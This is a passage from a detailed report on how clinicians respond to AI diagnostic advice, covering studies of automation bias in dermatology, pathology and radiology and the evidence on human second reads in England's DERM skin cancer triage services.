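change = (share of cases with clinician wrong, AI right) × adoption rate − (share with clinician right, AI wrong) × (1 − keeping rate)

An accurate AI is wrong in only a small share of cases, so clinicians' average accuracy can rise a good deal even if they are poor at rejecting its bad advice.

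### When a citation seems to support the answer

CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant) is a language-model system that answers dermatology questions and shows source passages from guidelines and a textbook. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested it on 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice text questions, which tested medical knowledge and reasoning but not the ability to read lesions. Physicians first answered unaided, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and finally kept or changed their original choice. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were CORA's own.

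Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted CORA's correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and kept a correct answer against its wrong advice in 31 of 48 (65%). Adopting correct advice added 14.9 percentage points to accuracy, and following wrong advice took away 2.3. The net 12.6 points is slightly more than the actual gain of 11.8 because physicians also changed six correct answers that CORA had agreed with. The harm from wrong advice is hard to see in the average, although physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA wrongly disagreed with them.

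How often they gave way depended heavily on whether they thought the passages backed CORA up.

| Physician's view of the passages | Changed a wrong answer when CORA was right | Gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When the passages seemed unhelpful, physicians were four times as likely to accept good advice as bad. When a passage seemed to support CORA, they accepted good and bad advice almost equally often, and kept a correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases. They had some reason to rely on the passages, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found support and 65.8% of the time on other questions. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably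 notice when this happened.

The 8 in 23 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The causation may also run partly in reverse, because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and someone already partly persuaded might have read a passage generously. Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge support separately from correctness, but did not vary the quality of the citations or include a group that saw answers without citations. The procedure also made physicians inspect every source before deciding, which a busy doctor may not do.

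### Dermatologists who hardly moved

Dermatologists have been harder to sway when assessing images. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, mostly through the German professional association. Each rated 24 lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating beside theirs, and could then adjust their own rating. The researchers made the AI wrong on five randomly chosen lesions and told participants it was about 80% accurate.

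The dermatologists were right about 64% of the time unaided, and always following the AI would have raised this to 79%. With its advice, they improved by about 1 percentage point. They adopted correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 487 of 569 (86%).

A doctor who ignored the AI would score 100% on the second figure, so a high score doesn't show that clinicians notice errors. To show that, a study needs to find that they give way to wrong advice less often than to correct advice. These dermatologists gave way to correct advice in 10% of cases and to wrong advice in 14%.

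The scoring partly explains this odd result. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. A dermatologist who had rated a melanoma 30 and moved to 58 after the AI's warning still scored as wrong, though in a clinic that much doubt might well lead to a biopsy. One who moved from 65 to 58 after a false reassurance scored as having lost a correct answer, so it was easier to lose a point than to gain one. However, participants moved the slider slightly further towards the AI's advice when it was correct than when it was wrong. They probably discounted nearly all the advice and barely distinguished the correct from the wrong.

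*Diagnostic performance of human-artificial intelligence (AI) collaboration in teledermoscopy*, a 2026 conference poster by Nätterdahl, Krakowski and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to remote practice. Twenty-one assessors read 1,597 referrals that real teledermoscopy services had received, first alone and then with an AI that sorts lesions into eight classes. When the AI disagreed with them, assessors corrected 41% of their wrong diagnoses and overturned 15% of their correct ones. They therefore kept 85% of their correct diagnoses, close to the German figure. They probably adopted the AI's correct advice somewhat more than 41% of the time, because the AI must also have been wrong in some of the disagreements where the assessor was wrong. Unlike the German dermatologists, these assessors clearly followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice.

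The assessors' average performance still barely changed. Sensitivity for malignancy went from 80% to 81%, which could be chance, and specificity from 90% to 91%. With the AI's help, assessors chose the right management for seven melanomas they had first missed. The poster concludes that there were no signs of deterioration, which is true of the averages. However, it does not report how many of the overturned correct diagnoses, if any, were melanomas, so it is unclear whether patients with melanoma benefited overall.

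### An AI that was fair, and doctors who gained unequally

Averages can also hide which patients benefit. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, simulated store-and-forward teledermatology with 364 photographs of inflammatory-looking skin disease. The participants included 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. They typed up to three diagnoses, then saw the AI's suggestion and could put it first, add it to their list or ignore it.

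Without AI, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of images and primary care physicians for 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The researchers gave some participants an AI that was right 47% of the time and others a version that was right 84% of the time, because the researchers had replaced many of its wrong answers with correct ones. The AI was about equally accurate on every skin tone.

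AI support raised the accuracy of both groups by more than a third of its starting level, but the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened for primary care physicians. They had made more mistakes on dark skin without the AI, so an AI equally accurate on light and dark skin had at least as many mistakes to correct there. The most likely explanation is that they accepted its correct suggestions less often for patients with dark skin. A hospital that audited only the software would have missed this problem.

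Two features of the study's design limit its evidence on whether doctors spot errors. One of its accuracy measures counted a case as right if the correct disease appeared among the doctor's original three diagnoses or in a suggestion the doctor had added, so wrong advice could not lower the score. Participants also learned the correct diagnosis after every image, so they could work out how far to trust the AI, whereas a remote reviewer may wait months for a biopsy result or never see one. Research on doctors' accuracy by skin tone is still sparse. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) included 16 studies after a literature search in June 2026.

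### Agreeing with an error without being misled by it

A lung pathology trial gives the most complete account of what happens when a real AI is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases from digital slides, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart and in random order. The AI was right on 97.7% of cases, and the pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without it to 91.7% with it.

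The AI was wrong on 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists, giving 120 readings. In 93 of them (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, which Guo and colleagues describe as adopting the erroneous label. This rate doesn't measure how often the AI misled the pathologists, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been correct without the AI but was wrong when shown its diagnosis.

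The two rates show a similar pattern to CORA's. Pathologists had the right answer unaided in 34 of the 120 readings and kept it in 22 of those (65%), and they adopted correct advice in 473 of 797 cases (59%). Half of the pathologists did the unaided reading second, so "kept" means only that they were right in both readings. Some of the 12 lost answers may reflect ordinary inconsistency from one month to the next.

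Most of the 81 readings are shared errors, cases that the AI and the clinician each get wrong on their own. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, a pathologist who was also wrong gave the same answer. The fourth, which asked where a tumour had spread from, had five, so some pathologists may have switched from one wrong organ to another.

If the AI's mistakes and the pathologists' mistakes had been unrelated, the pathologists should have been right on about 100 of their 120 readings of slides the AI got wrong (83%), but they were right on only 34. The obvious reason is that ambiguous slides are hard for both. Training can add to the overlap, because software that learns from experts' opinions can also learn their mistakes. Nätterdahl's AI, for example, learned mainly from cases whose diagnosis was the consensus of two dermatologists, with tissue confirmation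 for only a quarter.

The published counts make it possible to follow every AI error through three of the studies.

| Study | AI errors | Clinician right unaided | Clinician right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, text questions | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| Küper, skin lesions | 1,115 | 569 (51%) | 490 (44%) |
| Guo, lung pathology | 120 | 34 (28%) | 26 (22%) |

In CORA and the lung trial, more errors got through because the clinician did not know the answer than because the AI led the clinician to change a correct one. A better display, or a rule that clinicians answer before seeing the AI's output, might prevent the errors in the 12 readings in which a pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis. Neither would help with the 81 readings in which the pathologist needed something that the slide and the AI did not provide, such as another laboratory test or a colleague who sees the case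 differently. In remote dermatology, the equivalent would be feeling the skin, a fuller history or a biopsy.

The value of a second read depends heavily on this overlap. In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, the AI cleared 30 people who had cancer. A teledermatologist who catches 97% of cancers would find 29 of the 30 if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. If they caught the AI's errors at the lung pathologists' rate of 22%, they would find six or seven. These numbers illustrate the effect of overlap and are not forecasts for skin. To estimate the value of a second reader, a service needs to know how often the reader and the AI fail on the same lesion, as well as how accurate each is.

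### Counting the same evidence twice

When a clinician and an AI judge the same evidence, the AI's agreement can also distort the clinician's confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 radiologists from companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists judged chest X-rays with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Giving them the history improved their average performance, but showing them the AI's predictions did not.

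The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose half of patients like this one have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI also gives 60%. If the two estimates were independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds (1.5 × 1.5) to get 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. But if the AI responded to the same shadow, its prediction adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 60%.

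In the paper's model, double counting can make a radiologist's diagnoses worse, whereas giving good advice too little weight only wastes some of its value. The results fit this account. The AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so again neither was visible in the average.

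Other studies found the same rise in confidence. The lung pathologists rated their confidence at 8.3 out of 10 without AI and 9.1 with it, and Nätterdahl's teledermoscopy assessors rated theirs at 8.4 and 8.7. Much of the increase was justified in the lung trial, where accuracy also rose sharply, but it was harder to justify in Nätterdahl's study, where accuracy hardly changed.

### Does experience protect?

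The most striking evidence of automation bias in medical imaging comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

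| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were less affected, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop is far larger than expected from the skin studies. One possible reason is that the radiologists saw the suggestion without first committing to an answer, and another is the run of ten correct suggestions. The table contains no keeping rate because, without unaided answers, nobody can tell which wrong grades the radiologists would have given anyway.

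In the skin and pathology studies, more experienced clinicians were less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In Küper's study, more experienced dermatologists kept more of their correct answers but adopted less of the AI's correct advice. Dermatologists with more than five years in the specialty gained no more from the AI than those with less. Participants who trusted the system more followed more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. Training that simply raised or lowered trust would therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

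Less skilled readers usually gain the most. In the lung trial, junior pathologists improved by 12.5 points and senior ones by 4.4. Skilled readers can also get worse. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an older analysis of computer prompts in mammography, in which the prompts raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 points but lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5. A department that looked only at its readers' pooled results could miss such a decline among its best ones.

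### Time pressure and training

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI that made genuine mistakes. A ten-second countdown ran on screen for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

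In 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), the participant had been on the right side unaided but followed the AI to the wrong one. This figure cannot be compared with the third of correct answers that physicians gave up in the CORA study, because the 560 estimates include all those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

In the same data, the typical error in participants' estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI. However, 38 estimates followed the AI from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, while only 29 followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. Those changes did more harm than good for a laboratory that needs to know only whether a sample qualifies for the test.

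The countdown did not make such reversals more common (19 with it and 19 without), but it did seem to make them worse. The average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Participants also gave the AI more weight when hurried, moving on average 54% of the way towards its estimate instead of 48%. With only 19 cases on each side, the difference in severity is suggestive at best, and a ten-second timer only roughly reproduces the pressure of a long list of referrals.

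*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to test whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's report of the results, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant mistakes into some of the other group's. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

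Bad AI advice therefore still misled physicians who had twenty hours of training and were free to ignore it. It is unknown whether the training made them less likely to be misled, because every participant had taken the course. The comparison also somewhat overstates the harm of bad advice, because the other group received good advice and the gap between the groups includes any benefit from it.

### What staged cases leave out

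Errors are far more common in most of these experiments than in a working service. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and 5 of 24 skin lesions. In the example of 10,000 referrals, a second reader checking the lesions that the AI had cleared would see one missed cancer for about every 220 lesions. People find rare targets harder to spot, and months of reliance might also erode their skill, but a session of 20 or 30 minutes is too short to measure either effect. The lung trial's error rate of 2.3% is more realistic, but its findings about wrong advice therefore rest on only 15 cases.

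Planted errors, such as the falsified advice in Vienna, may also be easier to dismiss than real ones, because researchers who pick cases at random will often falsify the advice on easy cases. That could make human review look more effective than it would be in practice. The lung trial's low figure in the table above is consistent with this, though it comes from a different specialty.

Other differences could make clinicians look worse in a test than they are at work. They may take less care because their mistakes can't harm a patient. They often have no patient history and cannot ask for a sharper photograph, and in many tests they must give a diagnosis when the sensible response would be to call the patient in. A dermatologist who wrongly changes a diagnosis from "melanoma" to "unusual mole" in a test might still arrange a biopsy in practice, and the patient would come to no harm.

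The skin studies also group together errors with very different consequences. A clinician who abandons a correct diagnosis may miss a melanoma, remove a harmless mole, or confuse two conditions that need no treatment. A second read of lesions that the AI has called benign is meant to prevent missed melanomas. Its safety depends on how often clinicians keep a correct diagnosis of cancer when the AI is wrong, but Küper's 86% and Nätterdahl's 85% combine cancers with other conditions.

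## What do human reviewers catch in running skin cancer services?

Dermatologists who check lesions that DERM has labelled benign find about one cancer for every 250 lesions, according to published figures from English hospitals. They send between a quarter and a half of these patients for further assessment, and very few of those sent turn out to have cancer. Nobody knows how many cancers the reviewers miss, because hospitals rarely test patients whom both the software and the reviewer have cleared.

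### Who does the second read?

In the Birmingham and West Suffolk services that Thomas and colleagues studied, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every proposed discharge within 48 hours. The dermatologist saw the smartphone photographs and the patient's clinical information, including the history that DERM does not use. For some patients, staff had also taken photographs with a larger digital camera, but only the hospital's own dermatologists could see those.

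According to NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), the discharge goes ahead if the second reader agrees with DERM. If the reader disagrees, a hospital dermatologist reviews the images and decides whether to discharge the patient or arrange a clinic visit or biopsy. A cancer that the second reader notices therefore reaches a pathologist only if the hospital dermatologist shares the concern. The readers can see DERM's label, so this is AI-first review.

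A hospital can use its own dermatologist for the second read or one from the software company, according to NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2024). A diagram in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) shows a reader "paid by SkinAnalytics". This is a conflict of interest, because the company can make a better case for autonomous use if its readers rarely disagree with the software. But the readers also have a reason to disagree, because they are accountable if they send home a patient with melanoma and face little consequence for referring a harmless mole. Their high override rates suggest that caution has influenced them more. In a survey in Leicester, some staff doubted the skills of the company's readers, though only six people responded.

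### Salford's first three months

Earnshaw and colleagues followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at Salford, starting in November 2024. A dermatologist remotely reviewed 519 of them, including 208 whose images the software could not analyse. The other 311, which the AI had classified, are the best guide to what human reviewers caught, because Salford checks every discharge that DERM proposes.

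The reviewers discharged 231 of the 311 and sent 80 to clinic, where 35 had a biopsy. Four of these patients had a cancer that DERM had labelled benign, one a squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. All four would have been discharged without the review. The hospital therefore found one extra cancer for every 78 lesions reviewed, 20 clinic referrals and nine biopsies.

The remaining 711 lesions went straight to a dermatologist in clinic, who could see DERM's label, and 318 led to a biopsy. Three of these, an invasive melanoma and two basal cell carcinomas, were cancers that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis, a precancerous form of sun damage. The patients still saw a dermatologist because Salford does not discharge patients on that label. A hospital that gives actinic keratosis a low priority might have left the patient with melanoma waiting for months, so the number of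 cancers a service misses depends partly on what it does with each label.

For the 318 biopsied lesions, Earnshaw and colleagues compared three opinions with the pathologist's diagnosis.

| Opinion | Exactly right | Right type of lesion |
|---|---|---|
| GP's referral | 71 of 316 (22.5%) | Not given |
| DERM's label | 91 of 318 (28.6%) | 164 of 318 (51.6%) |
| Dermatologist in clinic | 196 of 318 (61.6%) | 240 of 318 (75.5%) |

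The last column uses a looser standard, under which "melanoma" is right for an unusual mole, for example, because both arise from the same kind of cell. DERM's rule of reporting the worst plausible diagnosis makes exact matches rare. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing the dermatologist only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign", to reduce the risk that a wrong label sways them. It is impossible to tell from their study whether the labels swayed anyone, because the dermatologists never recorded a diagnosis without them.

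The paper also reports a higher sensitivity for DERM than for the dermatologists, 95.3% against 88.5%. This comparison is unfair to the dermatologists because it counts a cancer as missed if they did not list cancer as the first diagnosis on the biopsy request. They had still been suspicious enough to request the biopsy, so none of these patients was sent home with cancer.

### Overturned discharges at other hospitals

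Reviewers in Birmingham and West Suffolk disagreed with DERM more often than Salford's did. With an older version of the software, reviewers at the two hospitals overturned 583 of 1,561 proposed discharges, and 12 of those 583 patients (2.1%) had cancer. With a newer version, they overturned 734 of 1,783 and found no cancers. In their discussion, Thomas and colleagues give the cancer rate among cases overturned under the older version as 1.2%, but that is the rate for West Suffolk alone.

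Finding no cancers in 734 overturned cases is encouraging, but the true cancer rate in such cases could still be as high as about one in 200. Hospital dermatologists often reached the same decision as the software, discharging 476 of the 1,317 patients whom the second readers had sent back to them.

A government-commissioned study, *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, found much the same at four sites. According to Skin Analytics, it covered 9,649 patients between February 2022 and April 2023. The second readers overturned 754 proposed discharges, and hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients. Seven had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinoma. The evaluators describe the second read as "risk averse".

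| Service | Lesions or patients reviewed | Overturned | Cancers found | Overturned per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, older DERM | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 | 49 |
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, newer DERM | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 | None found |
| Four-site evaluation | About 2,090 | 754 (36%) | 7 | 108 |
| Salford | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 | 20 |

Together, these reviewers found 23 cancers in about 5,750 reviews and overturned 94 discharges for each cancer they found. A few Birmingham patients may appear in two rows because the study periods overlap.

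Some of the cancers that DERM clears are serious. Company data in NICE's slides cover 12,856 lesions that DERM had cleared and that later had a final diagnosis. Of these, 100 were cancers: 33 melanomas, 16 squamous cell carcinomas, 46 basal cell carcinomas and five others. Second readers were checking DERM's benign results at the time and probably found many of these cancers, though the slides do not show how they were found.

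Human review can also work against the patient. NHS England's report describes 106 lesions that DERM had labelled melanoma but hospital dermatologists judged benign from the images. The report discusses them under the heading of additional melanoma recognition, which implies that they were melanomas, but it doesn't explicitly confirm this. All 106 had a biopsy, some after a delay. Dermatologists had marked four for discharge, and those patients reached a clinic only because they had another suspicious lesion.

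### What happened to the patients both cleared?

Earnshaw and colleagues report no follow-up of the 231 lesions that Salford's reviewers discharged. A cancer that both DERM and the reviewer missed would therefore count in the study as a correct discharge. This is verification bias, which arises when the result of the test under study affects who gets the definitive test. Here the definitive test was biopsy, and a lesion usually had one only if somebody had already found it suspicious.

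The bias inflates the measured accuracy of both the software and the reviewers. By the paper's figures, DERM caught about 141 of 148 known cancers. If four of the 231 discharged lesions were also cancers, its sensitivity would fall from 95.3% to 92.8%. The reviewers' result would fall much further, from four out of four cancers in their group to four out of eight. Without follow-up, the study shows that review caught at least four cancers, but not what share of the cancers in that group it caught.

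In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, the independent assessment written for NICE, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) found that none of the DERM studies they examined tested patients further after a dermatologist had discharged them. They therefore call the accuracy of the full pathway, software and dermatologists together, "largely unknown".

Verification bias can change whether DERM or dermatologists appear to catch more cancers. Marsden and colleagues ran DERM on images from a London clinic whose dermatologists never saw its output. The dermatologists caught 65 of the 67 known cancers, and DERM caught 63 at its live setting. At that setting, DERM also flagged as malignant 35 lesions that the dermatologists had discharged. The researchers analysed the images too long after the appointments to follow these up. If two of the 35 were cancers, DERM and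 the dermatologists would tie. If three were, DERM would be ahead.

*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 conference poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, is the largest evaluation. It covers 150,854 patients seen in 31 primary and secondary care services between December 2023 and November 2025. The authors, who all work for Skin Analytics, report that DERM caught 96.9% of melanomas, 98.1% of squamous cell carcinomas and 97.9% of basal cell carcinomas. The data include 9,643 known cancers, so at these rates the software would have missed about 217, leaving them for reviewers to find.

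In their poster, McLauchlan and colleagues say they avoided verification bias by having a dermatologist review every lesion. This reduces the bias, because the dermatologist can send some of DERM's misses for biopsy, but it cannot eliminate it, because the dermatologist's opinion is also the ground truth for benign lesions that were not biopsied. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistake a cancer for a benign lesion, it is counted as a success. The previous section showed how common such shared errors can be in other specialties. About 26,000 of the 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed also had no final diagnosis.

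The poster's results depend heavily on the choice of ground truth. DERM correctly cleared 87.1% of lesions that a dermatologist had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy had shown to be benign. Some gap is expected because dermatologists biopsy the harmless lesions that look most like cancer, but the higher figure relies on dermatologists' judgements that nobody checked.

Tracking which patients return is a less costly way to check for missed cancers than biopsy. Thomas and colleagues found no patients who went home after an assessment by either version of DERM and later returned with cancer in the same lesion. The four-site evaluation found no sign of wrongful discharge among patients who returned within six months, but six months is probably too short. NHS England's report identified 24 lesions that patients had checked again, on average 16 months after a DERM assessment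 and discharge by a dermatologist. Eleven were cancers: one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas. Some may have become cancerous in the meantime, and a few had been biopsied at the first visit without showing cancer.

### From 95% to 98%

The most useful estimate of what human review adds comes from a pilot in Leicester, which the consultancy Edge Health evaluated. A Skin Analytics dermatologist checked every lesion that DERM had labelled benign, according to Health Innovation East Midlands. From those data, NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, adding human review would raise this to about 98% (NICE, *Committee discussion*).

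Walton and colleagues had to remove the confidential Leicester counts from their published report, so readers cannot tell how many cancers the estimate is based on. They also warn that the sensitivity is uncertain because the study had no perfect ground truth. If reviewers and DERM missed some of the same cancers, the true sensitivity would be below 98%.

Marsden's trial offers a rough check. At its live setting, DERM missed four cancers, all basal cell carcinomas. The dermatologists missed two cancers in total, so they caught at least two of DERM's four and may have caught them all. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 98% means catching three in five of the AI's misses, which is within that range. But the London dermatologists had some advantages over a normal second reader because they were experienced in remote assessment, used images from a better camera, and did not know what DERM had concluded.

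In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, the AI cleared 6,610 people, 30 of whom had cancer. Suppose a second reader checks all 6,610, overturns 40% of the discharges and raises overall sensitivity to 98%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clears | 30 | 6,580 | 6,610 |
| Reader recalls | 18 | 2,626 | 2,644 |
| Reader agrees with discharge | 12 | 3,954 | 3,966 |

Reviewers find 18 of the 30 missed cancers but still send 12 people with cancer home. They recall about 2,640 people, or 147 for each extra cancer found. The service clears 42% of healthy people without a hospital review, down from 70%.

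A reader who recalled 40% of the cleared patients at random would catch 12 of the 30 cancers, so on these figures the dermatologist's expertise catches only six more. This comparison combines a sensitivity estimate from Leicester with an override rate from other hospitals. If Leicester's readers overturned fewer discharges, their expertise added more than six.

### What does each extra cancer cost?

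Marsden and colleagues estimate that a remote specialist review costs £115.44 and takes ten minutes. Having a hospital dermatologist review all 2,644 recalled patients would therefore cost about £305,000 and take about 440 hours, or £17,000 and 24 hours for each extra cancer found. The company's £17 fee for a second read would add £6,200 per extra cancer if it applies to each of the 6,610 cleared cases. Clinic visits and biopsies would add further costs.

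The second read also uses up much of the specialist time that the AI was meant to save. Without AI, dermatologists would review 10,000 cases once. With AI and a full second read, they would still review all 10,000, either as flagged cases or as second reads, and then look again at the 2,644 they had recalled, making 12,644 reviews in total. Some of this work moves from the hospital to the company's readers, but those readers come from the same short supply of consultants. Health Innovation East Midlands nevertheless reports that the Leicester pilot saved 263 minutes of clinical time per 100 patients. Second reads may be quicker than ordinary reviews, or the figure may exclude time spent by the company's readers.

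The four-site evaluation estimated that hospitals got back £1.70 for every £1 they spent on the service, and that this could rise to £2.00 without the second read. But the evaluators had limited data on the impact of missed cancers, which the second read is mainly meant to prevent. A single cost per cancer also doesn't reflect that finding a melanoma early can save a life, while finding a small basal cell carcinoma a few months sooner may make little difference.

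### Why did Salford need only 20 referrals?

Salford's reviewers sent 20 people to clinic for each extra cancer, compared with 147 recalls in the example. Two rates produce these figures:

recalls per extra cancer = share of cleared lesions recalled / share of cleared lesions where review finds a cancer

For Salford this is 25.7% divided by 1.29%, and for the example it is 40% divided by 0.27%. Salford's reviewers recalled a smaller share of patients, which explains a little of the gap, but the main reason is that they found cancers nearly five times as often. They found one per 78 lesions, while even a perfect reader in the example could find only one per 220, because the AI left no more than that to find.

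Chance may explain part of the difference. Salford's figure is based on only four cancers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 72 referrals per cancer. Salford's patients and software settings may also have differed from those assumed in the example.

The two figures also count different things. Salford's 80 patients went to a clinic, while most of the recalled patients in the other services first had a remote review by a hospital dermatologist. If that review discharged 41% of them, as in the four-site evaluation, and missed no cancers, the example would need 87 further assessments per extra cancer instead of 147. The pooled figure of 94 overturned discharges per cancer also suggests that 147 is somewhat too high. Salford's figure of 20 is the best among these services, and other hospitals should not plan on matching it.

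### Looking for one cancer in 220

In the example, sorting by AI cuts the proportion of cancers among the cases a reviewer sees from one in 17 to one in 220. Rare targets are easier to miss, partly because people stop searching sooner and partly because they want stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. They added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to a hospital's ordinary screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. A second reader's accuracy in a test with many cancers may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy in a queue of cleared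 lesions.

DERM's second readers still question the software's decisions. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, they overturned a slightly larger share of discharges with the newer version than with the older one, although they found no cancers in that period. Knowing that their only job is to catch the software's mistakes may keep them cautious. But a high override rate does not prove that they are looking carefully, because a reader can refer every slightly odd mole and still overlook an early melanoma that resembles an ordinary freckle.

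The studies also followed these services for only months. A reader who recalls hundreds of patients and learns that none had cancer has good reason to recall fewer. That could make the reader more accurate or just less careful, depending on which lesions they stop recalling.

### Can reviewers lose their skill?

Regular use of AI might also weaken the independent judgement that makes a second reader useful. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn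 into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

A fall of six percentage points matters, because every undetected adenoma is a missed chance to prevent cancer. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The patients or the workload may have changed between the periods, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline.

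Earnshaw and colleagues cite this study as evidence of automation bias, but the doctors in these examinations had no AI advice to accept. If the decline was real, the doctors had become worse at finding growths themselves, and hiding the AI's output would not restore that skill.

The finding may not apply to skin assessment. A colonoscopist searches live video while steering the camera, whereas a teledermatologist studies a still image that someone else has centred on the lesion. DERM could also affect skill by changing which patients dermatologists see. Some consultants told NHS England's researchers that they now see more complex patients in clinic. This might improve their judgement of difficult lesions, but it gives them less practice with the ordinary moles that make up most of a second reader's queue.

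None of the DERM evaluations described here measured dermatologists' unaided accuracy before and after they began working with the software. Marsden's trial could serve as a baseline, because it recorded what dermatologists at one London hospital caught without seeing DERM's output. Repeating that test with dermatologists who have since used the software for several years would show whether their accuracy has changed, if the researchers also followed up the patients the dermatologists discharged.

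## When, if ever, should the human check be removed?

Some English hospitals have removed the human check on lesions that DERM labels benign, and national bodies allow others to do the same under certain conditions. The best argument for removal is that dermatologists are scarce and could spend the time saved on patients with undiagnosed cancers in slower queues. But no study has followed discharged patients for long enough to show how many cancers a service misses without the check, and data are most limited for people with black or brown skin.

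### The letter of December 2022

In a position statement, the British Association of Dermatologists (2021), the specialty's professional body in the UK, welcomed properly regulated AI tools and expected them to improve care. On 6 December 2022, however, it wrote to the chief executives of NHS hospital trusts to object to how some of them were using AI on urgent referrals. The letter did not name DERM, but the trusts it listed were all clients of Skin Analytics.

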